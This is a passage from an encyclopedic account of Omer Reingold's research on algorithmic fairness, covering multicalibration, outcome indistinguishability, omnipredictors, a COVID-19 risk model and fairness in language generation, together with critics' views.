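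average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The sets can overlap, and they can be much finer than race or gender. Suppose one racial group has better credit on average than another, but both contain many well-qualified borrowers. A rule that compares only the two whole groups would allow a lender to favour unqualified members of the first over qualified members of the second. If C also contains the set of pairs that match qualified members of one group with qualified members of the other, the classifier must treat these borrowers similarly on average.

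This can also protect many individual pairs. Suppose the average distance over a set and τ are both 0.01. The average difference in treatment is then at most 0.02, so treatment can differ by more than 0.1 for at most a fifth of the pairs.

The number of expert scores needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets in C, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles that number. The scores may contain random errors, as long as these average out, and the similarity measure can be arbitrarily complicated. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a set on which the classifier breaks the rule. If it finds one, it adjusts the classifier to reduce the violation, and if not, to reduce the loss.

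Searching through C can take a very long time, and pseudorandomness, Reingold's earlier subject, helps explain why. Kim and colleagues show that an efficient method that worked for every C and still achieved low loss could distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no such method exists. The search is fast only when an efficient learning algorithm can detect the patterns in C, and the title's "computationally-bounded awareness" refers to this restriction.

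The 2018 paper shows that nobody has to write down the whole similarity measure, but it assumes that a right measure exists and that experts can estimate it. It does not resolve disagreements over what counts as similar. The guarantee excludes very small sets of pairs, and the sample must represent the people the guarantee is meant to protect. The paper describes its results as theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Rothblum, Kim and Reingold also worked with Úrsula Hébert-Johnson on multicalibration, which needs no similarity measure.

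### The Simons Collaboration

Reingold directs the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, which aims to give the subject firm mathematical foundations. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy for mathematics and basic science, announced the collaboration in June 2020 (*Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*). Work began in January 2021 with 13 principal investigators and $2 million a year for four years, extendable to seven, according to the foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*. The collaboration has continued past its first four years, so the foundation has presumably extended it.

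Some of the members' results show how a sensible policy can backfire. Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University modelled high schools that choose their grading policies to help their students get into college. If a standardised test is an imperfect predictor, adding it can make colleges' decisions more accurate and still widen the gap between schools. Ligett also found that a bank may need to make some seemingly risky loans, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

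The February 2025 annual meeting focused on generative AI. According to the Simons Foundation's *2025 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI spoke about whether chatbots treat their users fairly. Older definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, do not necessarily apply to a system that writes open-ended text. Kalai's group measured how ChatGPT's answers varied with the user's identity and found that reinforcement learning after the initial training significantly reduced harmful biases. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argued that wide access to AI does not make it democratic while a few companies decide what to build and release.

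One of the eight talks at the February 2026 meeting was about AI accountability, according to the programme in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how plaintiffs and auditors could gather evidence about AI systems they have little access to. Dwork presented an AI interviewer that assesses job-seekers' skills and is designed not to reward self-promotion over modesty. This resembles the 2012 problem of recognising that two people are similar when they appear different. Reingold is organising a sixth meeting for 4–5 February 2027, and the speakers listed in the Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* include Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of pseudorandom functions.

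### Reingold's public views and the critics

When the collaboration began, Reingold compared algorithmic fairness to the cryptography of the 1980s, when good work already existed but many basic definitions did not. He considers definitions of fairness based on group averages the most common kind and also the weakest, because an algorithm can treat two groups equally on average and still discriminate within them. A speaker at a 2018 conference counted 21 definitions of fairness. Reingold thinks the field needs them all, as cryptography needs many notions of secrecy, but he wants to know how they are related.

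The comparison with cryptography is limited because some fairness definitions contradict each other. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, later a member of the collaboration, and his co-authors proved that a risk score generally cannot satisfy two common definitions at once. The first is calibration within each group, which requires, for example, that about 30 percent of people given a 30 percent risk go on to reoffend. The second is equal error rates across groups. Reingold welcomes such results because they push theorists to be more creative. They also mean somebody has to choose between definitions, and in the Stanford interview he said computer scientists should work with legal experts, policymakers and sociologists.

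Reingold is uneasy about how quickly companies adopt the theory. He was used to debating ideas for a decade or two before anyone applied them, and told the Simons Foundation that he loved the pace but found it "kind of scary". In *Interview with Omer Reingold, professor of computer science* (2024), published by the Paris research institute IRIF, he called individual fairness powerful but hard to implement. He also warned that some data is too flawed for any method to repair, and that people should review algorithmic decisions and limit how far they rely on them.

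Other researchers doubt that mathematical definitions are the right tool. Brubaker (2025) reported in *The Challenges of Making Fair Machines* that the machine learning researcher Ben Recht considers a mathematical approach to algorithmic fairness misguided, but did not say whose work Recht had in mind. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely related to what happens to people, that the harm depends on the organisation using the algorithm, and that much of it is not discrimination.

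Ben Green of the University of Michigan bases a similar criticism on practical experience. He told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that he had helped build a system to predict which properties in Memphis needed investment. The team struggled to get usable data, the system stopped working soon after the handover, and the city could not afford the repairs or demolitions that the predictions were meant to guide. In later research, Green found that an algorithm can score well on accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand it or do not want the information. In his book *Algorithmic Realism*, he therefore asks data scientists to judge algorithms by their effects in the world.

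Green and Narayanan criticise a general way of working, not Reingold in particular. His own statements support part of their case. He has said since 2012 that fairness depends on social values, and the framework from that year leaves the similarity measure to public debate. In 2024 he listed the long-term effects of decisions, and the interaction between many decision-makers, among the field's open problems. He also suggested that a university could use predictions to decide which students need support, as well as whom to admit. But he usually tries to address these gaps with a richer theory, while Green would start with the institution and what it can do. Memphis had no money to act on any prediction, so a fairer predictor would not have helped it.

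## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Reingold developed both ideas with Michael Kim and Guy Rothblum, his co-authors on the 2018 paper about similarity measures. Kim earned his doctorate at Stanford under Reingold and was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted by Shafi Goldwasser, according to a speaker biography from Princeton University. Rothblum studied under Goldwasser at MIT and co-wrote one of Reingold's 2009 papers on differential privacy. He spent three years at Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab, where Reingold also worked, and joined the Weizmann Institute in October 2016, according to a biography from the institute. He later moved to Apple, which is listed as his affiliation on the talk page of the *Apple Workshop on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

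### Calibration in every group

Suppose a bank predicts the probability that each applicant will repay a loan. The predictions are calibrated if, among the people who receive probability v, about a share v repay. Calibration is a weak requirement. If the bank gives every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate, its predictions are calibrated but disadvantage the members who are good risks. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection C. The four presented the work at a machine learning conference in 2018.

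The exact definition allows for small errors. It uses p*ᵢ, person i's true probability given all the information available to the algorithm. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after setting aside at most a share α of S, for every value v, the average of p* among the remaining members who receive v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every S in C. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group be about right. If everyone in S has a true probability of 1/2, a predictor that gives half of them 1 and the other half 0 is accurate on average but badly calibrated.

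Hébert-Johnson and colleagues decide which groups belong in C by imagining an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked these people's potential, or they may have been lucky. The researchers therefore propose protecting every group that an efficient computation could have picked out in advance. C might contain every combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can describe. The groups can overlap and need not refer to race or gender.

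The same reasoning explains why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues strengthened calibration instead of equalising error rates, which generally conflicts with calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20 percent, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated, but the dry days in the first city were given an 80 percent chance of rain, while those in the second were given 20 percent. Since nobody could have identified the dry days in advance, the difference is not necessarily a sign of discrimination. The researchers accept that equal error rates may be appropriate in other settings, as a deliberate correction for past disadvantage.

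### The correction algorithm

The algorithm starts by giving everyone the prediction 1/2, or with the output of an existing predictor, and then repeats two steps:

1. Find a group S in C and a value v such that the members of S with predictions near v have an average outcome noticeably different from their average prediction.
2. Shift the predictions of those members by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.

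It stops when it finds no such group and value.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the prediction 0.3. Of these, 200 belong to a group that repays at a rate of 0.5, and the other 800 repay at a rate of 0.25. In total, 100 + 200 = 300 people repay, so the prediction is calibrated overall but too low for the 200 and too high for the 800. If C contains the group of 200, the algorithm raises their predictions to 0.5. Only the 800 still have the prediction 0.3, so the algorithm can now detect their error by checking the population as a whole, and it lowers their predictions to 0.25.

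If a share β of the population has an average error of δ, correcting its predictions by δ lowers the mean squared error by βδ². In the example, the two corrections lower it by 0.2 · 0.2² = 0.008 and 0.8 · 0.05² = 0.002. The mean squared error against the actual repayments falls from 0.21 to 0.20.

Correcting one group can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps it, so the algorithm may have to return to a group several times. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below 0. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴γ). The finished predictor is essentially a list of these corrections, so it stays fairly small however complicated the true probabilities are. Applying the method to an existing predictor hardly reduces its accuracy,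 and any large change it makes is an improvement.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the averages from a sample. Each question depends on earlier answers, so the algorithm could fit chance features of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy. If the answers reveal almost nothing about any one person in the sample, they cannot depend much on its chance features. Reingold had already worked on this use of privacy with Dwork and others in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015, listed in ML Anthology's *Reingold, Omer*). With this protection, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

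Finding a faulty group takes the most computation. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are almost 63 million ways to choose four of them and specify the answers, and the basic algorithm checks every group. A faster search needs a method that can find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever C contains one that is clearly better than guessing, a task learning theorists call weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some collections must therefore grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups.

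Multicalibration addresses only the unfairness that arises when an algorithm learns from data. The 200 better borrowers keep their score of 0.3 if the bank's records contain nothing that identifies them, or if their group is not in C. The guarantee is also weak for groups with few past loans. Even perfect predictions can reflect an injustice. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, its members may be less likely to repay, and a multicalibrated score will accurately show this.

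### Outcome indistinguishability

Calibration treats a probability as a frequency in a group, but a patient either survives five years or does not, and nobody can repeat the trial. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a good prediction without assuming that anyone can observe individual probabilities. Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona of the Weizmann Institute wrote the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2021.

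They use the predictor to generate artificial outcomes. For a random person i with prediction p̃ᵢ, flip a coin that gives outcome 1 with probability p̃ᵢ, and call the result õᵢ. Let o*ᵢ be the person's real outcome. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if every test A in the class obeys

|Pr[A(i, o*ᵢ) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In the loan example, one test outputs 1 if a person repaid. The probability of this is 0.3 for both real and artificial outcomes, so the original score passes. Another test outputs 1 if the person belongs to the group of 200 and repaid. The probability is now 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10 for real outcomes and 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06 for artificial ones. The original score therefore fails this test whenever ε is below 0.04, but the corrected score passes.

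A test may also have access to the predictor itself. Dwork and colleagues illustrate four levels of access with a medical board that audits survival predictions. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of questions a test may ask, and d is the number of bits that describe a person. The code-access bound applies to tests of polynomial size.

| Level | What the board sees besides the patient and the outcome | Matching fairness condition | Sufficient size of predictor |
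|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | Order of s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for that patient | Multicalibration | Order of s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any patients it asks about | None | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program itself | None | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Sample access corresponds to multicalibration because a test can now check whether a person belongs to group S, received prediction v and had outcome 1. If a predictor passes this test for every S and v, its predictions are calibrated within every group. Conversely, any collection of sample-access tests translates into a collection of groups of about the same complexity.

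At the top two levels, even fast tests can require a very slow predictor. Dwork and colleagues prove this with a population in which each "person" encodes a graph, and the outcome depends on the graph's number of cliques of a certain size. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. To check an answer about cliques of size j, a test queries the predictor on cliques of size j − 1 among each node's neighbours and adds up the results. The test is fast because the predictor handles the smaller cases. But a predictor that passes the tests at every size must be able to count the largest cliques, which researchers believe takes time n^Ω(k) for cliques of size k in a graph with n nodes. If so, no fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time. The result also covers code access, since a board that has the program can run it on any patient.

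Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores in American courts should at least be able to query the algorithm, because records of its past predictions allow only much weaker tests.

### What the definition borrows from pseudorandomness

The inequality above has the same form as computational indistinguishability, with real and artificial outcomes as the two sources of data. The correction method comes from the same area of research. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit its multiaccuracy version to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who found it in 2009 while studying how to imitate complicated sources of randomness with simple ones.

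A pseudorandom generator imitates randomness, whereas an outcome-indistinguishable predictor uses coin flips to imitate a world that may be entirely deterministic. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. Predicting a 1/2 chance of survival for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong by 1/2 for every patient.

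Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can withstand strong scrutiny and still be far from the truth. New information, such as a blood test added to a hospital's records, may expose its errors, and the correction algorithm can then continue from the existing predictions. The lower bounds are another departure from pseudorandomness, where the computation an imitation requires usually depends on the tests and not on the thing it imitates.

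### One predictor for many goals

Developers usually train a predictor to minimise one loss function, but the people who use it may have different gains and losses. Suppose one lender earns 2 units on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it should lend when the repayment probability is above 1/3. Another earns 4 units on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it should lend above 1/5. If all 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.3, the first lender refuses them all. Both lenders can use the corrected score without training a new model. The first then accepts the 200 better borrowers and expects to gain 100 units, while the second accepts everyone.

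*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. Reingold wrote it with Parikshit Gopalan, a former Microsoft colleague, and others. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that people can adapt to any loss function in a large family by applying a simple transformation to each prediction. The result must do almost as well on that loss as the best rule in C. The paper shows that every multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex loss functions that meet mild smoothness conditions. Such a predictor also does almost as well as weighted sums of a few rules from C, but not necessarily as well as rules that apply a cut-off to those sums. The guarantee can also fail for non-convex losses.

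*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers non-convex losses and needs only multiaccuracy and overall calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), which builds omnipredictors that make no random choices, explains that the theorem's multiaccuracy condition includes functions derived from the losses. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that the two conditions together are equivalent to a form of outcome indistinguishability whose tests compare losses. Omniprediction is weaker than the two together and does not require predictions to be right on average.

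### New populations and COVID-19

Survey researchers often have data from one population and want to draw conclusions about another. The usual method, propensity scoring, gives more weight to people who are under-represented in the source data, and it needs a separate calculation for each target population. In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern, Goldwasser, Frauke Kreuter and Reingold instead build one multicalibrated estimator from the source data.

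Suppose the better borrowers make up half of the borrowers in a new town instead of a fifth. The true repayment rate there is 0.375. The original score still predicts 0.3, while the corrected one gives the right average without repayment data from the town. The correction works only if each kind of borrower behaves the same way in both places and C captures the relevant differences between the populations. Kim and colleagues found in theory and experiments that their estimator was competitive with propensity scoring tailored to each target population.

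The best-known medical use of multicalibration came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Clalit, Israel's largest health organisation, had no individual patient data on the disease. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, began with a model of severe respiratory infection and sepsis. They trained and tested it on 1,050,000 Clalit members, of whom 11,718 had such an illness within a year. They then took death rates by age and sex from China, corrected them for Israel's population, and adjusted the model's predictions to match. Rothblum and Yona were co-authors; Reingold was not, but he had helped invent the adjustment method.

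Clalit began using the model in mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Barda and colleagues later tested it on 4,179 patients, 143 of whom had died. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 94 percent of the time. With a cut-off of 5 percent risk, it marked 15 percent of patients as high-risk, including 88 percent of those who died. The criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention marked 40 percent of patients as high-risk, including 98 percent of those who died.

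The adjustment made the predicted death rates much more accurate. But it corrected only the average in each group, so the goal was what the 2018 paper calls multiaccuracy. It also used only age and sex, because the team doubted the quality of the Chinese data on other illnesses. Barda and colleagues thought the main danger was that nobody could test the model on individual patients before using it.

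Reingold later worked with three members of that team. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) examines whether multiaccuracy still protects subgroups when patient data change between places or over time. Multicalibration remains uncommon in industry, which *MCGrad* (2025) attributes partly to methods that require users to define the protected groups by hand.

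### Back to complexity theory

More recently, Reingold has asked how much of multicalibration these applications need. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), by Casacuberta, Gopalan, Varun Kanade and Reingold, studies predictors that are multiaccurate on C and also calibrated over the whole population, though not within each group.

Multiaccuracy alone can be uninformative. Casacuberta and colleagues give an example in which C contains a rule that is right 75 percent of the time, but no rule that uses only the multiaccurate predictions beats guessing. This can happen for any C that pseudorandom functions can fool. If the best rule in C is right 90 percent of the time, rounding the predictions to yes or no guarantees only 80 percent accuracy. Adding overall calibration raises the guarantee to 90 percent. Achieving both is little harder than achieving multiaccuracy alone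 and is easy to implement with standard software, which is a practical reason to check overall calibration even when calibration within groups isn't required.

The same combination improves a central theorem of complexity theory, Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. Suppose every circuit of a certain size gets a function wrong on at least a share δ of inputs. Then, by the lemma, the difficulty is concentrated in a "hardcore" part of the inputs, where somewhat smaller circuits can barely beat guessing. Ideally this part makes up a share 2δ of all inputs, since guessing is wrong on half of it, which gives errors on a share δ.

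Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan obtained a hardcore set of density δ from a multiaccurate predictor. Sílvia Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan later reached density 2δ with multicalibration, but they had to assume the function is hard for much larger circuits. Limiting small circuits to an advantage of at most ε on the hardcore set requires an increase in size of order 1/(ε¹²δ⁶). Casacuberta and colleagues also reach 2δ using calibration and a weighted form of multiaccuracy, with an increase of order 1/(ε²δ²). For ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the increase from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴. Multicalibration still gives a stronger version of the hardcore lemma than calibration and weighted multiaccuracy do.

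Other researchers have extended the approach. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) uses a restricted form of calibration to study how random a source appears to efficient tests, and avoids the doubly exponential complexity of multicalibration. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) combines calibration and multiaccuracy to prove a hardcore lemma for functions with more than two possible values.

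### Language models

Yes-or-no predictions are the simplest case. The 2025 survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* lists efficient and meaningful definitions of calibration for generative models as an open problem. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends outcome indistinguishability to systems that generate richer outcomes.

*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) studies whether a generator can produce valid new examples while preserving the mix of groups in its data. It builds on a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed in 2024. An adversary chooses a language, which here means any set of valid items, and reveals its members one by one. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid items that it has not yet seen. But a generator that has seen equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits could succeed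 by producing only cats. Peale and colleagues therefore require the generator to output a probability distribution at every step, with each group's probability close to its share of the distinct examples so far.

They prove that this is possible in principle for any countable collections of languages and groups, even overlapping groups, under one technical condition. But no generator can succeed in every case, even with finite collections, if at each step it can only check finitely many times whether an item belongs to a given language or group. Such checks are enough when the generator does not have to be representative.

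Peale and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such a generator to preserve the balance of views in a carefully chosen dataset, and they present this as a formal version of one part of AI alignment. The choice of dataset matters because a representative generator would reproduce an unfair balance just as faithfully. Reingold, Goldwasser, Rothblum and others argued in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2026 conference paper, that filters outside a model cannot by themselves guarantee safety.
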